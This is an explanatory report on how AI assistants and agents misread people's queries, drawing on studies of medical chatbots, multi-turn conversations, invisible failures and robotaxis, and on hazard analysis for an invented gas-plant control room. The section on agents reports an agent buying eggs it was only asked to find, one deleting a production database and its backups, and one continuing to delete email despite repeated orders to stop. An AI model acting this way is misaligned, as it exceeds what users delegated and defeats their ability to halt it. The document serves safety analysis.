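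### The Oxford trial of language models

Large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies, handle ordinary wording far better. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports a randomised trial of whether these models help members of the public make better medical decisions. A team led from the Oxford Internet Institute ran the trial with 1,298 people in the UK.

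Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which also searches the internet). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant said what care they needed and named the conditions behind that choice. The team collected 600 responses per group.

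It also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and searched the conversations for any relevant condition that a model had mentioned.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
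| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants who used these models did much worse. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

The exchange therefore lost information in both directions. Models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had all the facts, but in about 69% when a person supplied the facts. People then included a relevant condition in their final answer in about a third of cases. This second loss was at least as large as the first, and improving models' language understanding alone would not reduce it.

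The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely to see what went wrong when users described their problems to the models. In 16 of them, the first message left out necessary information, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. The models also misread people. Two replies focused on a single term in the message that had little to do with the problem, in one case "Saudi Arabia". Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words; one was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Thirty conversations are too few to estimate how much of the loss came from models misreading users and how much from users leaving out information.

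In their replies, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. The replies gave them little help in telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. An operator who gets three possible causes for an alarm may have the same difficulty.

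Two tests without human participants failed to reveal these problems. In the first, the researchers scored the same models on 236 medical licensing exam questions chosen to match the scenarios. In some cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic while people using it scored below 20%. In the second, a language model played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real ones, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Their results also varied far less, and they struggled with different scenarios. Exam scores and tests with simulated users are therefore weak evidence that a supplier's system will understand its operators.

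The trial is limited because participants only imagined the symptoms, and so felt no fear or urgency, and because its data date from August to October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether people will do better with them. More medical knowledge could hardly have helped with naming conditions, but a newer model might help people more by questioning them, as a doctor does, and by putting the most likely answer first. Nobody knows whether current models do this well enough until someone repeats the trial with them.

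### How seldom chatbots ask

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) counted how often chatbots in real use ask users for information they have left out. They took logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. They compared these with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which one person plays the assistant for another. A language model labelled each turn by the step taken to establish understanding, such as asking for clarification or repairing a misunderstanding.

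The abstract reports that models were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification. This figure compares the two sides of the same chats, where users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%. The people who played assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of turns, so the study doesn't show that a human in the assistant's role would have asked more often.

The rate of repairs is better evidence of misunderstanding. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with chatbots, compared with 3% when a person played the assistant. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions were restarts of one from the previous half hour. The chatbots also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. A long reply may cover the user's intended meaning along with several others, leaving her to find the right part. The comparison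 is loose, though, because the chatbot and human conversations involved different tasks.

Users who have just dealt with one misunderstanding are also more likely to face another. In WildChat, users dealt with a misunderstanding in their first reply to the AI in 12% of conversations. After any turn in which they did so, the chance that they would do so again in their next turn was 30%. One misunderstanding may cause another, or hard requests may go wrong repeatedly, but the logs are not enough to tell which.

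A system that rarely asks questions isn't at fault if the queries are clear, and one that questioned every query would be useless in an emergency. Shaikh and colleagues therefore built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages. A model scores by asking for clarification or following up when a message calls for it, and by simply answering when it doesn't. Off-the-shelf models averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right on 96% of the messages that needed only an answer and on 2% of those that called for clarification or a follow-up.

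The low score depends partly on how the test defines when a system should ask for clarification. The researchers trained a program to predict from a user's first message how the user would continue, and used its predictions to decide which messages need clarification. "What causes tailbone pain?" is among them, though many people would want an answer first. An assessor who adapts the method to a plant or a hospital ward would do better to have experienced operators decide which queries are ambiguous. Choosing when a system should ask is a separate design problem, but testing that choice requires a list of queries sorted in this way.

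### When a request arrives in pieces

Operators rarely put everything into one message. A controller might ask about a pump, then mention that it restarted this morning, then add that the backup is out of service. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested 15 models on requests split across messages like this.

Researchers took tasks with known answers, such as writing a database query or solving an arithmetic problem, and split each into pieces. One language model played the user, revealing at most one piece per turn to the model being tested. In one task, the simulated user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight. Over later turns, it revealed that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. A program marked each answer the tested model attempted, and the conversation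 ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out.

Average scores fell 25 points, from 90% when the models got the whole request at once to 65% when they got it in pieces over several turns. The abstract gives the average drop as 39% and a figure caption as 35%, so anyone quoting the result should specify the measure. To check whether splitting the requests had damaged them, the researchers also presented all the pieces together as a list. If a model does well on both the original and the list but badly over several turns, the conversation itself is causing the difficulty.

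The models' best runs got only slightly worse. Most of the loss came from unreliability, which the researchers define as the gap between a model's best and worst runs of the same task. The models tended to guess missing details, offer a full solution too early, and then keep to it when later messages contradicted it. One successful demonstration therefore proves little to a safety assessor, who has to run the same conversation many times.

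Laban and colleagues believe that real conversations go worse than their simulated ones, because their simulated user always supplied everything needed and never went off topic. The Oxford result, where simulated patients did better than real ones, supports this. But the simulated user in Laban's study only gave the next piece of information, while a real person might object to a wrong answer, which could help. Laban and colleagues checked conversations by hand and found simulation errors in fewer than 5% of them.

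Later work suggests that developers can train much of the weakness away. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that raised the score of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 44.7% to 71.7% on this kind of test. That model dates from 2024, so the result does not show whether developers have done this in the products now on sale.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) used the same procedure with assistants that also retrieved documents. The assistants asked for clarification in 40.7% of turns, twenty times the rate in the chat logs, and attempted an answer in 44.2%. The opening messages here were obviously incomplete, such as a request for the population of an unnamed city. How often a system asks for clarification therefore depends heavily on the queries it receives, and a supplier's figure for one set of queries is a poor guide to the rate for another.

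### Failures that draw no complaint

Companies that run chatbots usually learn of failures from complaints, corrections and low ratings. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimated how many failures these signals miss. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judge 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and it labelled 63% as containing some kind of failure. Of those failures, 79% were "invisible", meaning that the user gave no overt sign of a problem, 12% were visible, and 9% had elements of both.

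The most common type is the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing. Another common type is the "silent mismatch", in which the reply serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that nobody points out the mismatch, as in the plant controller's exchange.

The 79% may include failures that users noticed, because someone who spots a wrong answer and closes the window leaves the same record in the logs as someone who believes it. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent one message and received one reply, so they wrote nothing after the failure that could reveal a reaction. In conversations with more than one turn, the invisible share was 50%. This figure is safer to quote, and it still means that a monitoring system based on complaints would miss half of the failures.

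All of this depends on a model's judgement. First, three models tagged each conversation with signals, such as "the user corrects the AI" or "factual error". Then a judge model, which saw only a summary of the tags, decided whether there had been a failure. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 94% of the failure labels. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

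The high agreement is less reassuring because both judges read the same summary. When they read the conversations themselves, kappa fell to 0.62. The models agreed little on the individual signals that matter most here, with a kappa of 0.21 for answering without needed clarification and 0.20 for making a silent assumption. Potts and Sudhof reviewed conversations by hand to define their categories, but the agreement they report is between models, not with people. Shaikh's team compared its labelling model with human labels on 30 conversations, and the model scored 0.75 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common labels equally.

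An organisation that wants to use such a judge on its own logs should first test it on a few hundred exchanges labelled by operators, including misreadings they already know about. The model may reliably detect a user's irritation but miss that the system read "running hot" as "running", and it cannot inspect the pump itself.

To find out whether newer models still fail in these ways, the researchers had four later models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, write new replies to 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of replies flagged for answering without needed clarification fell from 39.5% to 21.7%, and the share flagged for silent assumptions fell from 15.8% to 10.0%, though the judges agreed poorly on both labels. The newer model more often gave users more than they had asked for.

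The study also reports that most of the remaining failures are still invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user saw the new replies and so none could complain. The fall in the failure rate is better evidence, and it is the most direct sign in these studies that models from early 2026 misread single messages less often than those from 2023 and 2024. It is not evidence about longer conversations, and one of the models judged its own replies.

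### When the system acts for the user

When an AI system misreads a query and gives a wrong answer, a person can still question the answer before acting on it. But many systems, called agents, now carry out tasks themselves. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures into 12 types. They then compared cases in which the user took part at every step with cases in which the agent worked alone between checks.

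All 12 types occurred in both groups, but they took different forms. In the largest type, with 261 incidents, the agent went beyond what the user thought she had delegated. For example, when a student who took part at every step asked for a more professional portrait, a photo editor changed her skin colour, but she could see the result and reject it. In the other group, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it misread this as an order to buy them. He found out after it had bought a dozen for about $31.

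People also sometimes have too little time to intervene. In 60 incidents, they could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved an agent working alone. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. A read-back would have helped only if the agent had to wait for the reply.

A user may need a separate channel to stop an agent. An AI researcher at Meta saw an agent begin deleting her email and used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and shut down the program, and by then it had deleted more than 200 messages. This was a failure at uptake because the agent did not act on her commands. A test that scored only whether the software parsed the word "stop" correctly might have passed it.

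Like the accident reports, these incidents cannot be used to calculate rates. The incidents involving independent agents are also mostly recent, so some of the contrast may reflect newer products, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They add that neither database records how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether it had to ask for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result. An organisation can log all three for its own systems. It can also give the same model the same task with different permissions and see which settings let an operator catch a misreading in time. For example, Operator would have returned a list of egg prices if it had been allowed only to report.

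### Robotaxis and emergency crews

The person instructing a driverless taxi may be a firefighter or police officer who has never used the system, and the instruction may be a raised hand or a shout. In January 2023 San Francisco's transport agencies told the state regulator that firefighters could not stop a car operated by Cruise from driving over their hoses until they broke its front window. In April 2022 police in the city pulled over an empty Cruise car, which stopped, then drove off and stopped again further on. Cruise said the car had moved to a safer place for the stop. It may have understood the instruction, but the officers had no way to tell and could have thought it was fleeing.

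By August 2023, the city's fire department had logged more than 50 reports that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. Crews file these reports when a car gets in their way. The log leaves out the times when a car obeyed a signal, so nobody can calculate from it how often the cars misread signals.

The opposite problem, a system requesting human help too often, occurred on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. According to Waymo, which runs the city's largest robotaxi service, its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from staff that it is safe to go. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for replies added to the congestion. Waymo said it had adopted these checks out of caution when its fleet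 was smaller, and would now give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

A test of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the weakness, because a person would have answered the car's question promptly. The weakness appeared only when many cars asked at once. Evaluators who measure how often a system asks for clarification therefore also need to measure how long answers take when every unit meets the same problem and the same few people have to reply.

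## Listing the hazards and the questions operators will ask

To find out which messages in her control room could get someone hurt, a plant manager needs two lists before anyone writes an explainability requirement. Misreading rates for chatbots and robotaxis don't show this. The first list covers hazards and records what happens if each message between person and machine is absent, wrong, late or misread. The second records what operators will ask the system and how long they can wait for an answer.

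This example and its numbers are invented. Four parallel lines carry gas through a plant to its compressors. One operator supervises them from a control room with an AI assistant, which receives readings from the valves, pressure gauges and gas detectors. She can type or speak queries to it. It can recommend that she isolate a line, which means closing the valves at both ends, but it can't move a valve itself. A separate safety system shuts down the whole plant if the pressure or the gas concentration passes a fixed limit. Isolating one line pushes its gas into the others and raises their pressure, so isolating a healthy line as a precaution can cause harm.

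### What can go wrong with a message

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail and work out what each failure would do to the rest. They developed the method for hardware such as pumps and relays, but an analyst looking for sources of operator confusion can treat each message as a part.

Suppose the operator asks "Is line 4 isolated?" because a maintenance crew is waiting to open it. If the microphone doesn't pick up the question, she gets no answer and loses a few seconds asking again. If the assistant checks only the inlet valve, it may answer yes while gas can still flow back from the outlet, and the crew will open a live pipe. If the answer comes after she has gone on to ask about line 3, she may take it as the answer to that question. If the screen reads "line 4 isolating", meaning the valves are still moving, she may misread it as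 "isolated".

For each failure, the analyst records what the person receiving the message would believe and do next, and whether anything would reveal the error in time. An operator will notice a lost query because no answer comes, but she can't tell from a wrong "yes" that it is wrong. An assistant that exchanges 15 kinds of message gives 60 entries, and most will delay her by only a few seconds. The list should include the operator's corrections and refusals, which designers easily forget because they picture her asking and obeying. It should also include silences that she will interpret, as the crew of Air France 447 may have done when the stall warning stopped.

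### Working back from an unsafe action

Failure mode analysis starts from a failure, but in some accidents the equipment did what its designers intended. Near Cali, for example, the flight computer deleted waypoints because engineers had programmed it to. Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to catch such cases as well as failures. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), a master's thesis she supervised at MIT, applies STPA to a future military helicopter in four steps.

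At the gas plant, analysts would first define the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as gas escaping near people. Next they would draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The operator commands the valves and receives information about their positions, along with recommendations from the assistant.

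The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. For each command, analysts consider when it would be dangerous to give it, omit it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For example, leaving line 4 open is unsafe if it is leaking, and closing it is unsafe if lines 1 to 3 cannot take the extra gas.

Finally, the analysts work out how a sensible operator could take the unsafe action. For example, a supervisor may have shut line 3 for maintenance an hour ago and recorded this in the permit system, which the assistant cannot read. The assistant detects a leak and recommends isolating line 4, and the operator, who has just come on shift, closes it. No message was wrong, late or misread. An analyst checking the messages one by one could easily miss this hazard, because nobody had designed a message about line 3.

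STPA takes longer and requires people who know the plant well. A team could reasonably list the messages first and save STPA for the few commands that could kill someone.

Teams usually then rank their hazards on a risk matrix, a grid of probability against severity. Gregorian and Yoo object that a matrix tends to overlook hazards that nobody can quantify, so these come to light only after an accident. They propose judging how well the planned safeguard works and using that as a proxy for probability. This suits a new assistant with no failure history.

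Judging the safeguard may also show that an explanation is the wrong remedy, since it protects people only if the operator reads it, believes it and acts on it. A lock that prevents the crew from accessing line 4 until both valves have closed would protect them better than anything the assistant could display.

### An inventory for air defence

Cruz, Hoopes and three colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School made an inventory of this kind for AI systems that would advise air-defence crews. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (2021) divides an engagement into four functions: sensing a threat, communicating to settle on a response, engaging the threat, and checking whether the shot succeeded. It lists 30 safety concerns across these functions. The team then wrote three scenarios and drew a fault tree for each, a diagram that branches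 back from an accident to its possible causes. They identified 29 failure modes this way, all involving the communication function.

In one scenario, several systems defend an airfield against bombers and the cruise missiles they have launched. A strategic AI aid recommends dealing with the bombers, but the tactical aid chooses the missiles. In one failure mode, the strategic aid is "unable to process non-concurrence", meaning it cannot adjust when another part of the system rejects its advice. The team rated the likelihood of this as high and the impact as serious. They also listed the lack of any agreed procedure for such disagreements as a related failure.

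The disagreement in this scenario comes from another aid and its command post, but an operator can face the same problem when she queries a system. If she tells the gas-plant assistant that line 3 is already shut and it repeats "Isolate line 4", she can't tell whether it took her objection into account and still recommends isolating line 4, or never processed what she said. She may give in even though the system never processed her objection.

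The ratings are much less reliable than the list. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not quantify the risks of systems that do not yet exist, so they relied on experience. In their conclusions, they call the probability of the airfield conflict low in one passage and medium-high in another. They also rate the impact of user error as minor because the AI will make the recommendations, which assumes the recommendations are sound. Elsewhere they quote an analysis that partly blames the crew's overconfidence in their system for the shooting down of a civilian airliner by the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*.

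The list of 29 failure modes does not include a missing or unusable explanation. It does include mistrust of the AI's recommendation, but the remedy in the airfield scenario is to program the aid to weigh recommendations from several systems. Crews would then get better advice but still not know the reason for it. The gap may be partly due to the team's method, which started from what the equipment does and so would count a recommendation as working if it arrived on time.

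### Looking at one message from several sides

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, start instead from the interactions between person and machine. They draw each one's activities in a separate lane of a diagram and treat every arrow between lanes as an interaction that might fail. They apply a general list of failure modes to each interaction, adapt these to the system, and trace the causes and effects of each failure mode.

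They call their general lists "lenses", and work through two of them for a message from machine to person. The human-intent lens covers whether the person uses the output as the designer intended, misuses it, abuses it or stops using it. The machine-behaviour lens has six parts:

- Accuracy is how often the output is acceptable. The gas-plant assistant might name the wrong line in one alarm out of 50.
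- Bias is a persistent pattern in the errors. Perhaps most of them concern the oldest line, which has the fewest detectors.
- Variability is how much the output differs when the input stays the same. Two operators might ask the same question and get different answers.
- Stability is how little the output changes after a small change in the input. A gust of wind over the detectors might switch the recommendation from line 4 to line 3 and back.
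- Uncertainty covers how the system handles doubtful data and reports its own confidence. The assistant might give a detector overdue for calibration the same weight as the rest.
- Robustness is how well the system copes at the edge of the conditions it was designed for, such as a restart after a long shutdown.

Their worked example is an invented air traffic system that recommends where to fit an unplanned arrival into the landing sequence. It was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an aircraft with a fuel emergency an earlier landing. The failures they list include a recommendation that "is incomprehensible to the operator" or takes too long to understand.

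Larwood and colleagues find that a controller who repeatedly receives incomprehensible recommendations may start ignoring the system, or may follow its advice anyway. They find two possible causes of such recommendations: unusual data that degraded the system's performance, and a sequence that kept changing in response to small changes in the input. Better wording would not stop a sequence from changing every few seconds, so an analyst should look for the cause before writing a requirement for an explanation.

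The example shows how to use the method but does not test whether analysts who use it find more hazards. An analyst also has to extend the method to the operator's queries. A full analysis of the gas plant would give dozens of entries, but these three matter most here.

| Hazard | How the exchange fails | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Misread query | The operator asks whether line 4 is isolated, and the assistant checks only the inlet valve and answers yes | A crew opens a pipe that still contains gas |
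| Unexplained recommendation | The assistant displays "Isolate line 4", and the operator can't tell a leak from a faulty detector | She delays while gas escapes, or closes a healthy line |
| Ignored objection | She replies that line 3 is already shut, and the assistant repeats its recommendation | She gives in and the pressure rises, or she ignores the next recommendation, which is right |

### The questions operators ask

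MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections, is the early model for a system that answers questions about its own advice. It applied several hundred if-then rules and prompted the doctor for facts as needed. If the doctor typed WHY at a prompt, MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the larger goal that the rule served. After MYCIN had reached a conclusion, typing HOW displayed the rules that had led to it.

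MYCIN's answers matched its reasoning because they showed the rules it used, but they could leave out what a doctor most needed. William Clancey, who later built a teaching program on MYCIN, gave the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug stains developing teeth, but the rule did not include this reason. A doctor who typed WHY would see only the rule, which gave no guidance on when to make an exception.

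Operators also have questions that WHY and HOW do not cover. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) contains a bank of questions developed partly through interviews with 20 designers of AI products. The questions include why the system gave this output, why it didn't give another, what would happen if the input changed, and how well the system performs. Designers see many users, but they were answering on those users' behalf, so the bank is better used as a starting point than as a complete list. Operators who run a process also need to know what comes next, which was the last of the three questions Earl Wiener heard from pilots.

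The form of a question can determine what engineers have to build. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, use the example of a robot that inspects drums of nuclear waste. An operator might ask why it went to waypoint C instead of waypoint B. To answer, the software needs a record of what the robot's sensors detected and how that changed its plan. A safety inspector might ask why the robot can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum. The robot has never tried to go there, so instead of consulting a record, the software has to test the instruction in its planner without moving the robot and report which rule blocked it.

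If engineers settle the design before anyone lists the questions operators will ask, the system may lack the information to answer some of them. Luckcuck and colleagues propose sending all of the robot's information to the component that makes the decisions and builds the explanations. They had not yet built this design, and it relies on explicit logical rules for the main decisions, so a deep-learning system could not simply copy it.

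### Collecting the questions

An analyst can start with a task analysis, a step-by-step account of what operators do, what they decide and what they need to know to decide it. Watching a few shifts helps, because people describing their work leave out steps that have become automatic. The gas-plant operator might forget to mention that she always looks at the neighbouring detector before she believes an alarm. Her habit suggests that the assistant should be able to answer a question about that detector.

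In a scenario interview, the researcher describes a particular moment and asks people what they would want to know. Luckcuck and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers interviewed 16 people with a stake in nuclear robotics this way, then compared the answers with how people explain things to each other. This works better than asking "What should the system explain?", since most people have never had to think about that in general. Interviews with only 16 people can identify kinds of questions, but they provide little evidence of how often operators would ask each one.

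It also helps to answer people's questions as they come up, because one answer often leads to another question. *Information That Matters* (2024) had people with little knowledge of AI decide whether to adopt two AI systems, and explained the systems aloud as the participants asked about them. Those who thought a system was risky asked about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. The participants represented people affected by a system's decisions, not operators. But if operators differ in the same way, an analyst who interviews only volunteers keen on the new assistant will hear too few questions about the intentions behind it.

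The question bank is most useful at the end of an interview, to check for questions nobody has raised. If the analyst reads it out at the start, people will probably agree that they want everything in it.

Published research can also narrow the list of questions. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center reviewed 236 articles as a first step in developing AI systems to work alongside pilots and air traffic controllers. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) found two main groups of users. Developers need information about a model's internal operations, while end users need information about its results or behaviour. On this evidence, the gas-plant inventory can mostly leave out questions about how the model works inside.

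Theis and colleagues intended the review as a starting point for studies of particular jobs. Much of it concerns what leads people to accept an AI system, but operators may accept one that gives bad advice. They also cite workshops in which experienced pilots and controllers expected trouble with dividing tasks, teamwork and monitoring in highly automated workplaces. An inventory based only on one operator's exchanges with one screen would miss questions such as "Has anyone already dealt with this?"

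Suppose interviews at the gas plant produced six questions. During a gas alarm, the operator has 120 seconds before the whole plant shuts down. The valves take 40 seconds to close, she needs 20 seconds to select and confirm the command, and she spends 25 seconds checking her own displays. That leaves 35 seconds for the assistant. The times in the table cover asking the question, getting the answer and reading it.

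| Question | Type | Seconds available |
|---|---|---|
| Why line 4? | Why this | 10 |
| How sure is it that there is a leak? | How sure | 10 |
| What happens if I wait another minute? | What if | 10 |
| Why not lower the pressure instead? | Why not that | 15 |
| What will happen in the other lines once I close it? | What next | 15 |
| Which valves did you check? | What the answer covers | 30, with a crew waiting but no alarm |

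The five alarm questions would take 60 seconds, so the operator can ask three of them at most. A ten-second limit allows an answer of perhaps 20 words. If nearly every operator wants to know "why line 4?" and experiments show that the answer helps, the assistant should display it with the recommendation so that operators don't spend time asking.

### Turning a hazard into a requirement

A requirement such as "the assistant shall explain its recommendations" is no use to an assessor, because almost any text on the screen would satisfy it. The requirement should state what the system must explain, to whom, when and how well, and how someone will test this. For the hazard of an unexplained recommendation, it might read as follows.

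| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Who | A qualified control-room operator with no training in machine learning |
| What | The readings that led to the recommendation, and any readings that contradict them |
| When | With the recommendation, during a gas alarm, in a form she can read within 10 seconds |
| How well | In at least 90% of trials, operators correctly judge within that time whether the readings indicate a leak or a faulty detector |
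| How tested | Twenty operators each face 10 simulated alarms during other work, half of them caused by faulty detectors and in random order |

The proportion of false alarms in the test matters as much as the pass mark. If only one alarm in ten came from a faulty detector, an operator who answered "leak" every time would score 90% and pass without reading anything.

The "who" and "when" also limit what the requirement covers. Leue and colleagues distinguish the context in which something happened from the context in which someone explains it. If the plant shuts down at night and an engineer has to find out why in the morning, she needs a longer explanation and has more time to read it, so the team should write a second requirement for her. Meeting these requirements does not prove that the readings on the screen actually produced the recommendation, so that needs a separate test.

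### How the inventories go wrong

People in interviews can ask for more information than they would use. Asking for another item takes little effort, and refusing one may feel reckless in a safety-critical job. If the team grants every request, the screen will fill up and the operator will have to search ten lines for the one she needs. The analyst can check for this by running the same scenario as a timed simulation and recording what people look at before they act. Items that people request but don't read under pressure may still belong in training or a log.

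Operators also fail to ask questions they should. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) reports a pilot interview about a system whose predictions would assist factory staff. The interviewee expected that experienced people would not request an explanation on simple tasks if the prediction matched their mental model. This is only one person's forecast, but it fits what happened to the controller whose assistant displayed "19 hours".

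An operator who has just been told that line 4 is isolated will seldom think to ask "Which valves did you check?", and interviews alone might never have put that question on the list. The analyst gets it from the misread-query hazard, by working out what the operator would have had to ask to discover the error. Every hazard in which the operator feels no doubt should lead to a question in this way, and the system should answer that question without being asked.

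Rare situations are the hardest to cover because operators describe the shifts they remember, and few have experienced the worst one. Cruz and colleagues decided that missile defence involved too many threats and failure modes to address, so they limited that scenario to disagreements between the crew and the AI. Larwood and colleagues recommend analysing the whole range of conditions a system is designed for, but acknowledge that checking whether that range is defined correctly is an unsolved problem.

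One partial remedy is to consider ordinary events in pairs. Maintenance on line 3 and a gas alarm on line 4 are each routine, but they are dangerous when they coincide. Twenty such events make 190 pairs, which a team can review in a day or two. The team should also consider each event happening everywhere at once, because pairs alone would not have predicted the problem in San Francisco's blackout, when many robotaxis requested help at the same time. After the system goes into service, someone should record every query it could not answer and every recommendation that operators rejected, and add the unexpected ones to the inventories.

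## Specifying what the system does when it does not understand

Once a team has listed the queries that could hurt someone if misread, it has to decide what the system should do when a query is unclear. Four responses are acceptable: the system can act on its most likely reading and state that reading, ask a clarifying question, decline and give the reason, or hand the query to a person. Acting on an unstated guess is not acceptable, because that is how the "19 hours" answer misled the plant controller.

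Suppose the operator at the invented gas plant types "Steps to isolate the line we worked on yesterday", and the maintenance log shows work on three lines. The assistant can't move valves, but she will probably follow the steps it displays, so a misreading could lead her to close a healthy line. The assistant could put the heading "Isolating line 4" above the steps so that she can object, or it could ask "Line 4 or line 3?" If she asks it to close the valves, it should decline and explain that it can't control them. If the log and the permit system conflict on which line is safe to close, she may not know either, so the assistant should refer the matter to the shift supervisor.

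A clarifying question helps only if the operator can answer it. If designers do not also let the system decline a request or hand over the task, it will ask questions the operator cannot answer, or it will guess.

### Different messages for different failures

When a query fails, the operator's next step depends on which of Clark's four levels it failed at. If compressor noise drowned out half of what the operator said, she should repeat it. If the assistant transcribed "bleed down line 4" correctly but has no entry for "bleed down", she needs to use another term, because repeating the request won't help. If the assistant understood the request but cannot carry it out, she should stop rephrasing and do the job another way.

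"Sorry, I didn't get that" applies to all three cases, so it doesn't help her choose. It can also lead her to simplify a query that was already complete, as some participants did in the voice-assistant experiments.

A system can't report a query it never detected. Designers can address this by having it acknowledge every query it receives, so that the operator learns to treat a missing acknowledgement as a sign that the microphone is off.

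Aviation has fixed words for most of these cases. In *CAP 413* (2026), the radio manual of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), "SAY AGAIN" asks the sender to repeat all or part of a message, "CONFIRM" asks for verification, and "UNABLE" means that the speaker cannot comply. "ROGER" means only that the speaker has received the last transmission, while "WILCO" means that the speaker understands it and will comply. When an assistant displays "OK", the operator cannot tell whether it has only received the message or has understood it and will comply. "STANDBY" means wait and is neither an approval nor a denial.

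The rules also save time by letting a receiver ask for only the part of a message they missed. Under the CAA's *SERA.14075 Exchange of communications*, a receiver in doubt must request a repetition, and can limit it with a phrase such as "SAY AGAIN ALL AFTER" followed by the last word they heard. An assistant could likewise ask "Isolate line what?" instead of making the operator start again.

A refusal should give the other person a next step. In air traffic control, a reason normally follows "UNABLE", and a controller who refuses a requested change of route or level must offer an alternative when circumstances warrant it. Training material from the FAA (2022) also tells pilots to say "UNABLE" whenever they cannot safely comply, and says controllers are prepared to repeat, clarify or give other instructions. Controllers who doubt that an aircraft can comply can state the alternative in advance,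 using the phrase "IF UNABLE [alternative] AND ADVISE" from the CAA's *Appendix 1 to AMC1 SERA.14001 General*.

The radio vocabulary is weakest when the listener doesn't understand a message. *Read-back or Hear-back*, an article on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, advises crews to request "Say again" even when they are unsure which waypoint is meant or where it is, but hearing an unfamiliar name again won't tell them its location. *CAP 413* expects people to use plain language where no standard phrase fits. A designer can do better than either by having the system name the word it doesn't know and offer the nearest words it does: "'Bleed down' not recognised. Vent, or drain?"

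### What read-back catches

Pilots read back only some of what controllers tell them. The CAA's *SERA.8015 Air traffic control clearances* lists what they must always repeat, including route clearances, permission to enter, cross, land on or take off from a runway, and numbers such as levels, headings and speeds. They should not read back plain information such as the surface wind. The radio manual describes needless repetition of simple messages as one of the most common faults in radio use. The gas-plant assistant could follow the same principle by reading back the line and valves in any query about isolation, but displaying a requested temperature chart without reading back the request.

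The controller must also listen to the read-back and correct any error at once, saying "NEGATIVE I SAY AGAIN" before the right version. Shorter messages are easier to read back and to check. *CAP 413* limits each message to three phrases, and the FAA reports that in studies from the 1990s, pilots made more read-back errors as controllers' messages became more complex.

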